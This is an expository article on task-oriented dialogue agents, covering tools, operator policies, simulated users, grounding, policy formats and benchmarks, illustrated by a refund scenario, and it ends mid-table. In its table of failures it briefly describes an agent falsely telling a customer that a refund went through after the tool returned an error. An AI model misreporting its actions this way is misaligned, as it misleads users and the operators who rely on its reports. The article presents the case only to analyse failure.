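# Task-Aligned Dialogue Agents: Following Intents, Constraints and Procedures under Uncertainty and Adversarial Users

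## Dialogue agents, their tools and their instructions

A task-oriented dialogue agent is a computer program that talks with a person in ordinary language to complete a task for them, such as booking a flight, changing a delivery address or refunding a purchase. Researchers have built such systems for decades, at first for narrow jobs like giving out bus times over the telephone. Newer ones rely on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. The term "dialogue agent" now refers to a language model that talks with a user and can also act through software tools.

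Mistakes are more serious when a dialogue agent can take actions. It can correct a misstated return deadline in its next message, but if it sends a refund to the wrong card, another message won't return the money.

### The user, the operator and the agent

The user is the person who wants something done. The operator is the organisation, such as a shop or a bank, that deploys the agent and sets its rules. Operators often pay a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a language model instead of training one themselves. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models distinguishes operators from users by their role in the conversation, so a programmer who builds an app and then chats with it is both. The constitution also counts Anthropic as a party whose instructions carry weight, because the company trains the model and is responsible for it. In an ordinary refund conversation,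 the customer's request and the shop's rules are what matter, and the developer stays in the background.

The operator is usually absent during the conversation, so it gives its instructions beforehand in the system prompt, a text that the application places before the user's first message. In customer service, the system prompt normally contains the policy, which is the operator's written rules for the agent. The agent must therefore apply these rules to requests that nobody foresaw, without being able to ask their author. At most, it can transfer the customer to a human employee.

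All of this reaches the model as one long text, so the application has to mark where each part comes from. OpenAI's Model Spec (2024) lists the labels "developer" (formerly "system") for the operator's instructions, "user" for the customer's messages, "assistant" for the model's own output and "tool" for what the software returns. Because the application sets these labels, a customer who types "I am the store manager and I authorise this" still appears under the user label, though a model may trust the claim more than the label warrants.

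### Tools and the database behind them

A language model by itself only produces text. A tool is a function that the application offers to the model, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Programmers describe each tool with a name, a short explanation of when to use it, and a list of the arguments it takes. A tool call is output in which the model names a tool and fills in its arguments.

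OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, breaks the process into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the conversation and the list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the corresponding code.
4. The application sends the output back to the model.
5. The model returns a reply for the user, or another tool call.

The model only proposes a call, and the application executes it, so the call can be checked before it runs. OpenAI also offers a strict mode that makes calls follow the declared format. This ensures that a refund call has an order number and an amount in the right places, but the order number may be wrong, and the customer may not be owed the money. The guide advises developers to have code supply any values the application already knows, so that the model has fewer chances to get them wrong.

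Most useful tools read from or write to a database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer-service agents, built a fictional shop with records for 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Some of its tools only look things up, while others change the records by cancelling an order or registering a return. The agent cannot browse the database. It learns only what its calls return, and the user learns only what the agent passes on. Yao and colleagues write the effect of a call as

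(s_db, a_db) → (s′_db, o_db)

where s_db is the content of the database before the call, a_db the call, s′_db the content afterwards and o_db the output that goes back to the agent. A call that only reads leaves s′_db equal to s_db. The step is deterministic: the same call on the same records always has the same effect.

A single turn can therefore include work that the user never sees. Suppose a customer who has already given an order number writes, "Has my lamp shipped?" The application adds the message to the conversation and sends the whole text to the model, which outputs a call to the order-lookup tool. The application runs the lookup, adds the order record to the text and sends everything to the model again. This time the model outputs an ordinary sentence, "Your lamp has not left the warehouse yet," which the application shows to the customer.

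The tools' code enforces some of an operator's rules. In the *τ-bench* shop, for example, a call produces an error if it uses a payment method missing from the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy text. The cancellation tool for the same benchmark's fictional airline will cancel a ticket whether or not the fare allows it, and the policy requires the agent to check this itself before calling the tool.

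### From a pipeline to a single model

Before language models could handle all of this, designers split the work among separate components. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (2017) lists language understanding, a dialogue state tracker, a component that learns which action to take next, and language generation. Much of that design's vocabulary is still used.

An intent is what the user wants to bring about, whether or not they have fully stated it. Someone who writes "these headphones hurt, can I get my money back?" wants a refund, so that is the intent. In the pipeline literature, the word usually has a narrower meaning, which is a label that the software picks from a fixed list. A slot is a named piece of information that the task needs. For a refund, one slot is the item, and its value here is "headphones". The dialogue state, or belief state, is the system's running record of what the user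 wants. In this example, it shows that the user wants a refund for headphones and that the order number is still missing.

Zhang (2025), in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, follows one request through the whole pipeline. A user wants a restaurant in the south of town, and the understanding component turns the user's sentence into `inform(area=south)`. The state tracker adds this to the user's earlier requests for a moderate price and modern European food, and a database search with those values finds one match, Restaurant Alimentum. A decision rule, which the literature calls the "dialogue policy" (distinct from an operator's written policy), then selects the action `recommend(name=Restaurant Alimentum)`. Finally, the generation component words the action as "How does restaurant Alimentum sound?"

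If a slot was empty, the system asked for the missing information. *Conversational Agents for Complex Collaborative Tasks* (Allen, Galescu and colleagues, 2020) describes a caller who needs a bus from City Hall tomorrow. The request fills the origin and date slots, so the system asks for the destination and then queries the timetable. Better trackers kept several possible states at once. If the speech recogniser could not tell "City Hall" from "Seaton Mall", and either place might be the origin or the destination, the tracker assigned a probability to each of the four possible states. The system could then ask the caller to confirm one of them.

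The design worked for tasks that fit on a short form, but a bot for table reservations had no slot for a question about home delivery. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) says the earliest systems followed a fixed diagram, with the system's questions as nodes and the user's possible answers as the links between them. Later versions learned from data, but extending them to a new domain required a large collection of hand-labelled example dialogues.

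End-to-end systems, which *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) contrasts with the pipeline, learn to produce a reply from the conversation and stored knowledge without separately specified components. Zhang considers pre-trained language models such as GPT-2 and T5 the turning point. Researchers trained these models further on task dialogues until one network did all four jobs. Larger models such as ChatGPT needed far less of this extra training because they could follow written instructions.

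The parts of the older pipeline are still recognisable in an agent with tools. The arguments of a tool call correspond to the slots, the conversation so far serves as the dialogue state, and the model chooses an action whenever it produces a tool call or a reply. The agent is much easier to extend than a pipeline, because an operator can add a rule by adding a sentence to the system prompt. But a pipeline kept an explicit dialogue state that a programmer could read, sometimes with probabilities attached, whereas a single model doesn't keep one unless someone adds it. Without one, the operator has to judge whether the model has understood the customer by looking at its messages, its tool calls and the state of the records afterwards.

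### A refund for a pair of headphones

An online shop uses a dialogue agent to handle refunds. A customer, Maya Lind, wants her money back for headphones that cost $80 and arrived 12 days ago. The shop's policy has four rules:

- The agent must verify the customer's identity before it opens an order.
- The customer must ask for the refund within 30 days of delivery.
- The money may go only to the card that paid for the order.
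- Before any change to the records, the agent must state the details and get an explicit "yes".

The retail policy that Yao and colleagues wrote is similar, though it sets no deadline and also allows refunds to an existing gift card.

The agent has four tools. `find_customer` takes an email address and a postcode and returns a customer number. `get_order` returns an order record, `refund_item` records a refund, and `transfer_to_human` passes the conversation to an employee. `refund_item` checks only that the order exists and that the card is in the customer's profile. Maya has two cards in her profile, and the tool would accept either the one ending in 4417, which she used to buy the headphones, or the one ending in 9052. It would also record a refund on day 45 or without Maya's consent, because the time limit and the consent requirement exist only in the policy.

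In one correct conversation, Maya writes that the headphones are uncomfortable and that she wants a refund. The agent asks for her email address and postcode, calls `find_customer(email="maya@example.com", postcode="30112")` and gets back customer C208. It asks for the order number, which is 5513, and calls `get_order(order_id="5513")`. The record belongs to C208 and lists headphones at $80, delivery 12 days ago and payment by the card ending in 4417. The request is within the deadline. The agent writes that it can refund $80 for the headphones to the card ending in 4417 and asks Maya to reply "yes" if she agrees. Only after she does, it calls `refund_item(order_id="5513", item="headphones", amount=80, card="4417")`. Once the tool reports success, it tells her that the refund has gone through.

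| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order 5513, status of headphones | delivered | refunded |
| Order 5513, refund amount | none | $80 |
| Order 5513, refund card | none | ending in 4417 |
| All other records | | unchanged |

The last column shows the goal state, which is what the database should contain when the agent has done the task correctly. Many conversations can lead to it. For example, Maya could give the order number in her first message, or mistype her postcode and have to repeat it.

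### Simulated users

Testing how reliably an agent handles this request requires someone to play Maya many times. Recorded conversations work poorly for this because their lines are fixed. If the agent asks for a postcode where the human clerk on the recording asked for an order number, the next recorded line no longer fits. Hiring human testers for every new version of an agent is slow and expensive, so developers use a user simulator, a program that plays the user in a test. Older simulators followed hand-written rules, and current ones are usually language models.

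Yao and colleagues gave a language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, a written instruction with the user's identity, wishes and preferences. For the headphones it might read: "You are Maya Lind, postcode 30112. You want a refund for the headphones in order 5513. You are in a hurry and write very short messages." The simulator sees this instruction and the conversation, but none of the agent's tool calls. Formally its turn resembles a database call:

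(s_user, a_user) → (s′_user, o_user)

Here s_user is the instruction and the conversation so far, a_user is the agent's latest message, o_user is the simulated reply, and s′_user is the conversation with the new messages added. This step, by contrast, is random, so running the test again produces a differently worded conversation with the same goal. When the simulated user has nothing more to ask, it sends a stop signal, and the test program compares the database with the goal state.

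The comparison is fair only if the instruction leaves one correct outcome. A simulated user with no stated preference between two payment methods may choose differently from one run to the next, and the records will then differ even if the agent makes no mistake. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote each instruction until they found no more ambiguity. The method is cheap, since a retail conversation cost them about $0.61 in model fees, including $0.23 for the simulated user.

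Companies also run such tests before they change a live service. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes the practice at the digital bank Nubank, where researchers compared simulated conversations with real ones and then measured how the changes suggested by the simulation affected customers. They made these checks because a simulator of unknown fidelity "can actively mislead".

In one *τ-bench* conversation, the simulated customer accepted a lamp that the agent recommended without checking whether it had the features in her instruction, so the agent's mistake went uncorrected. Real customers do this too, though perhaps at a different rate. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats the simulator as part of the measuring apparatus and cites research in which the simulator's persona or dialect changed the measured outcomes while the agent's capability stayed the same. *Lost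 in Simulation* (2026), which uses *τ-bench*, calls simulated users "unreliable proxies for human users" in its subtitle. A score from such a test therefore applies to a particular agent paired with a particular simulator, and separate evidence is needed to show how far it applies to real customers.

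## What carrying out a task requires beyond fluent conversation

A dialogue agent is task-aligned when it does the task the user intends, within the operator's constraints and by the required procedure. For Maya Lind, that means verifying her identity, getting her "yes", and refunding the headphones to the card used to buy them. An agent can write a warm, grammatical and relevant reply at every turn and still fail to refund her.

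The definition breaks down into six requirements. Each reply in this table would read well in a transcript, and each fails one requirement only.

| Requirement | Situation | Fluent reply that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the intended task | Maya has asked for her money back because the headphones hurt. | "Sorry to hear that! Loosening the headband by two notches usually helps." |
| Keep track of the conversation | Maya has already given the order number. | "Happy to help with your refund. What is your order number?" |
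| Respect the constraints | Maya asked for the money on her other card and confirmed the details, and the agent paid it there. | "All done! Your $80 is on its way to the card ending in 9052." |
| Take the steps in order | The agent has opened order 5513 without verifying Maya. | "Your headphones arrived 12 days ago, so you're in time. May I have your email address and postcode?" |
| Report truthfully | The refund tool has returned an error. | "Your refund of $80 has gone through." |
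| Stop when finished | The refund has gone through and Maya has said thank you. | "Before you go, shall we check your last five orders for other things to return?" |

Some of these failures are hard to notice. Maya would be pleased with the refund to her other card, and only the policy rules it out. The early lookup leaves the database exactly as a correct conversation would, but if someone other than Maya were typing, the agent would have told them what she bought and when it arrived.

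The false report does more harm than the others if nobody catches it, because Maya will wait for money that isn't coming. The honest reply would admit the error and offer to transfer her to an employee. An agent might also stop too early, thanking Maya for her "yes" and ending the conversation without calling the refund tool.

Identifying the task is easy here because Maya knows what she wants. Allen and colleagues point out that in complex problem-solving, the goal often starts vague and changes as the work goes on. When a user asks one of their systems to analyze food insecurity in Sudan, the system first asks whether child malnourishment would be a suitable measure.

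Some authors use "task alignment" to mean only identifying the task. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, define it as the ability to align with a user on the intended task, and they end each test conversation when the model commits to carrying the task out. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions made without seeing the whole situation.) The wider sense, which includes carrying out the task, suits customer service better because an agent can understand Maya perfectly and still pay the wrong card.

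### Neighbouring ideas

General capability is what a model can do once someone has explained the task. It overlaps with task alignment, but Dai and colleagues found that identifying the task is partly separate from being able to do it.

An agent that follows instructions literally can miss what the user meant. Suppose order 5513 also contained a phone case, and Maya wrote, "Refund order 5513, the headphones hurt." Read literally, her message is a request to refund both items. A task-aligned agent would propose refunding only the headphones, or ask about the case.

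Alignment with human values concerns whether an agent's conduct is good, and the operator's rules may not be good. A lender's agent could carry out a predatory policy without making a mistake. Conversely, refunding Maya on day 45 might be kind, but it would break the shop's rule.

User satisfaction can differ from task success, so it is an unreliable substitute, although operators can measure it with a survey. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the two differed. In it, 180 people used an assistant to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, and each decision came with a list of requirements. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, while the others got a recommendation immediately. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, and two of the three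 that each person saw broke a requirement. For example, one lock would take two weeks to arrive, although the brief allowed one week for installation.

The people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation, compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and also accepted more of the correct ones, 76% compared with 61%. Some of their extra satisfaction was deserved, because their recommendations matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group got a random match. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the questions from the effect of a better fit.

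More troubling, people in the group that answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. The same misplaced confidence would make Maya more likely to accept the error if an agent asked which card she preferred and then paid a card the policy rules out.

### How speakers establish that they understand each other

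Between people, a question of that kind is usually a sign of understanding. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term "grounding" for the process by which speakers try to reach a shared belief that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", and he says "yeah" before she answers "no". Alan's question was fine the first time, but he hadn't succeeded in asking it until Barbara understood it.

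Clark and Brennan divide such an exchange into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of understanding it. People look for positive evidence, not just the lack of a complaint. This evidence may be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", an appropriate next turn such as an answer to a question, or continued attention. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, had already argued that taking part in a conversation requires more than uttering the right sentence at the right time.

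How much evidence people want depends on the stakes. They let a casual remark pass, but when someone reads out a book's identification number, the listener repeats it. The shop's policy requires a similar grounding step, in which the agent states the item, the amount and the card, and Maya accepts them with an explicit "yes". She would find it tiresome to confirm everything else this way, and Clark and Brennan argue that speakers try to minimize their joint effort.

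A language model's replies are weaker evidence of understanding than a person's. A model can answer nearly any request with "Sure, I can help with that," whether or not its next tool call will be correct.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often models use grounding in conversation. They took 300 conversations between people, drawn from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or fundraiser was due to speak, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the English lessons, teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages and the model did so in 0.6%. The model never asked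 for clarification in the emotional support or charity conversations.

The researchers traced part of this gap to training on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. The longer they trained an open model on such data, the less its use of grounding matched people's. In the data, questions were rarer in the preferred answers (14%) than in the rejected ones (18%). Prompting GPT-3.5 to check its understanding helped only partly. Its follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations rose from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%, and still often came at different points from theirs.

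Few people contact a shop for emotional support, so evidence from ordinary requests matters more here. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of people using chat assistants and found that users clarified in 6% of their turns and the assistants in 2%. The paper summarises this as models being three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but it is comparing humans in the user's role with models in the assistant's role. In MultiWOZ, a collection of booking dialogues in which a person played the assistant, the assistants also clarified in just 2% of turns.

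Other differences were larger. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model and 3% with a person. The comparison is rough because the collections contain different tasks, but the pattern fits a model that guesses first and leaves the user to correct its mistakes.

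The same researchers built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in the logs. Depending on the message, the model should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question, or answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They handled 96% of the messages that needed no question correctly, but only 2% of those that did. The labels are based on how users continued after a particular assistant's reply, so a direct answer marked wrong may sometimes have been fine, though 2% is still very low.

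### An early test of keeping track

An agent must keep track of the user's answers to its questions. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, tested whether general language models could do this in booking conversations without special training. At each turn, the model listed the slots and values that had changed, and a program added them to a running record. The program used this record to search the database, and the model then wrote a reply.

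Their main measure of tracking, joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns at which the whole record is correct. On MultiWOZ, ChatGPT scored 0.13 with only a description of the domain in its prompt and 0.27 with a few examples added. The best specially trained system scored 0.60. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the correct record, the share of dialogues in which it reached the user's goal rose from 0.31 to 0.47 without examples and from 0.44 to 0.68 with them. Many of its failures therefore came from a faulty record rather than poor replies.

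ChatGPT did better in real conversations than in the automatic test. When annotators talked to it directly, 76% of the 25 dialogues succeeded, with about one clarification or correction in each. The annotators noticed and repaired mistakes, which was not possible in the automatic test.

These results are dated, since the ChatGPT of early 2023 is several generations old. Some of its errors were badly formatted records, which strict modes for tool calls now prevent. The measure is also hard to apply to agents that keep no written record of slots, and newer tests such as *τ-bench* check the final database instead.

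### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, concerns a chatbot reply that was clear and relevant but wrong about the airline's rules. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot wrote that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page on the same website that excluded claims made after travel.

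Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions, applied for the reduced fare within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline paid nothing. It argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Rivers also found that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages.

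The Air Canada case illustrates that an agent can cost a customer money without changing any records. A later message could have corrected the chatbot's statement of the rule, but Moffatt had already bought the tickets. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular.

### The argument from fluency

The case for treating fluency and task alignment as separate things can be set out in four steps:

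1. Fluency is a property of the text. A reply is fluent if it is well formed, relevant and suited to the occasion.
2. Whether an agent has carried out a task depends on facts outside the text: what the user wants, what the policy allows, which tools the agent called and in what order, and what the records now contain.
3. The same fluent text can appear whether those facts are right or wrong.
4. So a fluent reply does not establish that the agent has carried out the task.

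The third step is the one to test, and the refund example supports this. The reply "Your refund of $80 has gone through" is true only if the call succeeded, but an agent could give the same reply after an error.

This conclusion is modest, because fluency could still be a good sign of success without guaranteeing it. To show that operators shouldn't rely on fluency, one must also show that fluent failures are common and that people often miss them. There is some evidence that people miss them. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues had instructions to check each recommendation against the requirements, and even those who answered no questions accepted 39% of the faulty ones. However, the researchers planted those faults, so the figure doesn't measure how often models make errors.

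### Whether stronger models close the gap

One could object that, as models improve, fluent failures may become so rare that the distinction stops mattering. Greater capability has probably helped with two of the six requirements. In Hudeček and Dušek's test, ChatGPT kept track of the conversation much better than most of the smaller open models. On identifying the task, *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that newer models asked more questions. DeepSeek-R1 8B, which works through a problem before answering, asked 354, while the older Llama 2 13B asked 276. These counts include irrelevant questions, so they show that the newer models were more ready to ask, but not necessarily that they were better at judging when to ask.

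But other results suggest that how a developer trains a model matters here, as well as how capable the model is. In the 2023 experiment by Shaikh and colleagues, GPT-4 asked follow-up questions in 12% of its emotional-support messages, while a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained by an older method asked them in 29%, close to the human rate. On RIFTS, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 25%, the same as GPT-4o. All of these models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

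None of these studies measured whether agents take steps in order, report truthfully or stop at the right time, so they neither support nor refute the objection for those requirements. Even the strongest model would still have some difficulty with constraints. A better model may apply a rule more reliably once it knows it, but it couldn't work out from Maya's messages that her shop refunds only the card used for the purchase. If the policy omits that rule, a strong model is as likely to get the refund wrong as a weak one.

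## How intents, constraints and procedures are written down

An operator has to write its rules in some format before an agent can apply them. The four common formats are a frame with slots, a prose policy, a workflow graph and an executable precondition. Each can represent only part of Maya Lind's refund.

### One refund in four formats

A frame is a form made up of slots. Partway through Maya's conversation it might look like this:

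```
refund
  customer:   C208
  order:      5513
  item:       headphones
  card:       (empty)
  confirmed:  (empty)
```

The agent acts once the form is full. Maya can fill two slots with one sentence, or go back and change an answer. In the Stanford lecture *Personalized & Social Dialogue Agents*, Lam describes "worksheets" that add a question and an action to each row. In a worksheet for disputed bank charges, the answer "credit card" leads to a question about which charge is disputed, and any other account type leads to a transfer. The developer writes only the expected path, and general-purpose software handles customers who answer out of order, ask something else or change their minds.

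A plain frame has no place for the deadline, and "9052" is a perfectly valid entry in the card slot. The policy in prose covers both points:

> Verify the customer's identity before opening an order. Refund an item only if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery, and only to the card that paid for it. State the details and get an explicit "yes" before changing any record.

All four rules are there, and a language model can reason from them about cases they don't mention, such as headphones that arrived as a gift. But ordinary software can't test a tool call against a paragraph of English until a person or a model has interpreted it.

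In a workflow graph, the nodes are steps or decisions and the edges show what may follow what. *Multi-Agent Procedural Graph Extraction with Structural and Logical Refinement* (2026) gives a fuller definition, which also counts actors and constraints among the nodes. For the refund, the graph could be:

| Node | What the agent does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for email and postcode, calls `find_customer` | Match: 2. No match: 6 |
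| 2 | Asks for the order number, calls `get_order` | Within 30 days: 3. Later: explain and end |
| 3 | States the item, amount and original card, asks for a "yes" | "Yes": 4. "No": end |
| 4 | Calls `refund_item` with those details | Success: 5. Error: 6 |
| 5 | Tells the customer that the refund has gone through | End |
| 6 | Calls `transfer_to_human` | End |

The graph makes the sequence of steps explicit, but it is easy to overlook that node 2 has no edge for an order that belongs to a different customer. If Maya asks at node 3 whether the shop sells softer ear pads, no node covers her question either.

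An executable precondition is a test that software runs before it carries out a tool call. With *o* for the order, *i* for the item, *a* for the amount and *c* for the card, the refund rule becomes:

refund_item(o, i, a, c) may run ⇔ verified(owner(o)) ∧ days_since_delivery(o) ≤ 30 ∧ c = original_card(o) ∧ confirmed(o, i, a, c)

The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". The last condition holds only if Maya said "yes" to exactly these details, so her consent to a refund on card 4417 doesn't permit one on card 9052.

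The formula gives a definite answer for every call, but it differs from the prose in two ways. First, the policy counts the days until Maya *asks*, while the formula counts the days until the call runs. If she asks just before midnight on day 30 and confirms ten minutes later, the software will refuse the refund. Second, "if and only if" makes the four conditions sufficient as well as necessary, so the formula would allow a $500 refund for $80 headphones, or a second refund for the same pair, as long as Maya agreed. A human clerk who read the prose would probably refuse both. The formula also doesn't specify what the agent should ask Maya or how it should explain a refusal.

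### Conditions on order and conditions on outcome

A condition on the final state concerns only what the database contains at the end, for example that the headphones have the status "refunded" and the money went to card 4417. An ordering rule concerns the sequence of events that led there. If a conversation consists of events e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, then "verify before refund" means:

for every i such that eᵢ is a refund, there is some j < i such that eⱼ is a successful verification

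Suppose one agent verifies Maya before refunding her, and another verifies her afterward. Both leave the same order record, but only the first has followed the rule.

A precondition on `refund_item` can enforce this rule, because `verified` becomes true only after a verification has succeeded. However, Maya's shop has a stricter rule: the agent must verify her before it *opens* an order. An agent that opens order 5513, then verifies her and gets her "yes", will pass the check on the refund call even though it has already broken the stricter rule. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) make this point formally in *PolicyGuide*: a check attached to a later action can block that action, but it cannot undo an earlier violation. The shop would need a separate precondition on `get_order`.

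Kang and colleagues classified every requirement in the policies of τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, to see how common ordering rules are. An argument-level requirement can be checked from the values in the tool call and some arithmetic. Checking a process-level requirement also takes information from the conversation or an earlier lookup. A workflow-level requirement makes one step wait for the result of another.

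| Policy | Argument-level | Process-level | Workflow-level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 14 | 27 | 2 | 43 |
| Retail | 0 | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| Telecom | 1 | 22 | 27 | 50 |

The telecom rules for an overdue bill set out steps in a fixed order. The agent must confirm that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept it, take the payment, and check that the bill now shows as paid before telling the customer it is paid. The retail rules for a return require a delivered order, a confirmed list of items and an acceptable refund method, but in no particular order.

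The researchers sorted the requirements by hand, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they treat retail authentication as process-level because an agent could gather the evidence at any time before changing a record. But the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation, which seems to be an ordering rule.

### Describing services in text

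Adding a service to a frame-based system usually meant labelling new conversations, a problem that *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) calls the "ontology bottleneck".

Schema-guided dialogue avoids this by including the form in the model's input. A schema lists a service's intents and slots and describes each in plain language. The shop's schema might contain an intent `RefundItem`, "get money back for something you bought", with a slot `order_id`, "the number on the order confirmation". For a slot with a limited set of values, such as the reason for a return, the schema also lists those values. The model reads these descriptions and the conversation, then predicts which intent is active and what belongs in each slot. Another shop can supply its own schema without retraining the model.

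Rastogi and colleagues released the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset in 2019 to test this. According to *SGD-QA* (2021), it has about 20,000 conversations involving 45 services, and 78% of the test portion comes from services absent from the training data. Many domains include several services that do similar things through different interfaces, according to *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019). The challenge's baseline system had no domain-specific components, so it could handle new services. These services can share slots and functions with familiar ones, so calling them "unseen" can overstate how new they are.

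Performance also depends on how the descriptions are worded. A later dataset, SGD-X, contains five rewrites of every schema, each further from the original wording. *Zero-Shot Generalizable End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog System using Context Summarization and Domain Schema* (2023) reports that two of the best schema-guided systems performed significantly worse on the rewritten schemas.

Today's tool definitions, with their names, descriptions and arguments, follow much the same idea and share its main limitation. A schema describes the information needed for a refund, but it doesn't normally include the rules for when the shop owes one.

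### Dialogue plans computed from actions

Designers have to draw workflow graphs by hand, and large ones are hard to maintain. In *Generating Dialogue Agents via Automated Planning*, Botea, Muise and colleagues (2019) had software compute the graph instead. The designer describes each action separately, with its precondition and possible outcomes, then states what is true at the start and what must be true at the end.

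For the refund, the designer could write:

| Action | Precondition | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for details and look up the customer | not verified | verified / still not verified |
| Open the order | verified | in time / too late |
| Ask for a "yes" | in time | confirmed / declined / unclear |
| Refund the item | verified, in time, confirmed | resolved |
| Explain the deadline | too late | resolved |
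| Close the request | declined | resolved |

At the start none of these facts is true, and the goal is "resolved". A program called a planner searches for a graph of actions in which each action's precondition holds whenever the conversation reaches it, every possible outcome has an edge, and every node has a path to the goal. Here the graph has to begin with verification, because no other action is possible yet. An unclear answer to the request for a "yes" leads back to the same question.

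In this approach, the order of steps follows from the preconditions. If the shop decides that a manager must approve refunds, the designer adds an action for getting approval and makes approval a precondition of the refund, and the planner computes the new graph.

Botea and colleagues also represented uncertain information. Their travel planner had one fact for "we have the destination" and another for "we may have it". If it had a possible destination stored, the plan was to ask the traveller to confirm it instead of asking where they were going. In a human resources product, one planning application with 1,166 lines of code replaced four programs totalling 3,702 lines. In most of 100 randomly generated planning problems, the finished plan was at least four times the size of the description it was generated from, and in extreme cases 16 times. These results measure only how compact the descriptions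 are, so they don't show how well the conversations went.

Planning still requires the designer to anticipate every relevant outcome. The system matches the user's words to a fixed list of intents and sends replies it can't interpret to a catch-all branch. The researchers left for future work conversations in which the user temporarily changes the subject.

### The Action-Based Conversations Dataset

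In most early datasets, agents looked things up but rarely had to refuse a request or follow a procedure. *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 10,042 conversations in which one person played a customer of an online shop and another played its agent. The customer received a short prompt describing what they wanted, such as to keep a subscription for another year. The agent had a manual covering 55 intents, each with its own sequence of actions, and carried out those actions by clicking buttons such as "Verify Identity". Agents first had to score at least 80% on a 20-question quiz about the work, which a fifth of the applicants passed.

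One of the two tasks is Action State Tracking, in which the model reads the conversation up to the point where the agent acts, then predicts which button the agent presses and the values that go with it. The value a customer asks for can be wrong, such as 30% off when the manual allows 15%. The best model got 65.8% of the actions right.

In Cascading Dialogue Success, the model must also decide at each turn whether to act, speak or end the conversation. Its score is the share of the remaining steps that it predicts correctly, averaged over all turns. The best model scored 31.9%, and people scored 82.7%.

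That gap probably overstates how much better people were at following the manual. Whenever it was time to speak, the model had to pick the human agent's actual sentence out of 100 candidates. The best model did so 22% of the time, but some of the other candidates may have been just as good. The researchers measured people's success in ordinary conversations instead. When people had to choose from the same long lists as the models, they did worse than the best model at identifying the intent (85.5% against 90.5%) and the button (79.0% against 88.5%).

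In another experiment, which is more relevant to the choice of format, Chen and colleagues used the manual to rule out buttons that didn't belong to the predicted intent. They expected this to help, but one model's score fell from 31.3% to 30.6% because a wrong guess about the intent sometimes ruled out the right button. When they supplied the correct intent, the same restriction raised the score from 32.3% to 32.7%. The differences are small and the models are old, but the problem is general, since a strict procedure can't help a customer if the agent has chosen the wrong one.

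### What a tester writes down

An operator writes rules that apply to every customer. A tester also has to describe one particular customer by specifying the customer's hidden goal, the facts the customer may reveal, and the goal state. The agent receives none of this description directly.

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark JourneyBench. Each simulated customer has a "user seed" containing the intended path through a workflow graph, details such as an applicant number, and instructions for talking naturally. The tester specifies the expected sequence of tool calls rather than a final database.

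A mistake in any of the three parts can make a correct agent fail. In these examples, the tester has set up Maya's refund badly:

| Part with the mistake | Tester's mistake | What a correct agent does | Why it fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | The instruction asks for a refund of order 5513, which here also contains a phone case | Refunds both items | The goal state lists only the headphones |
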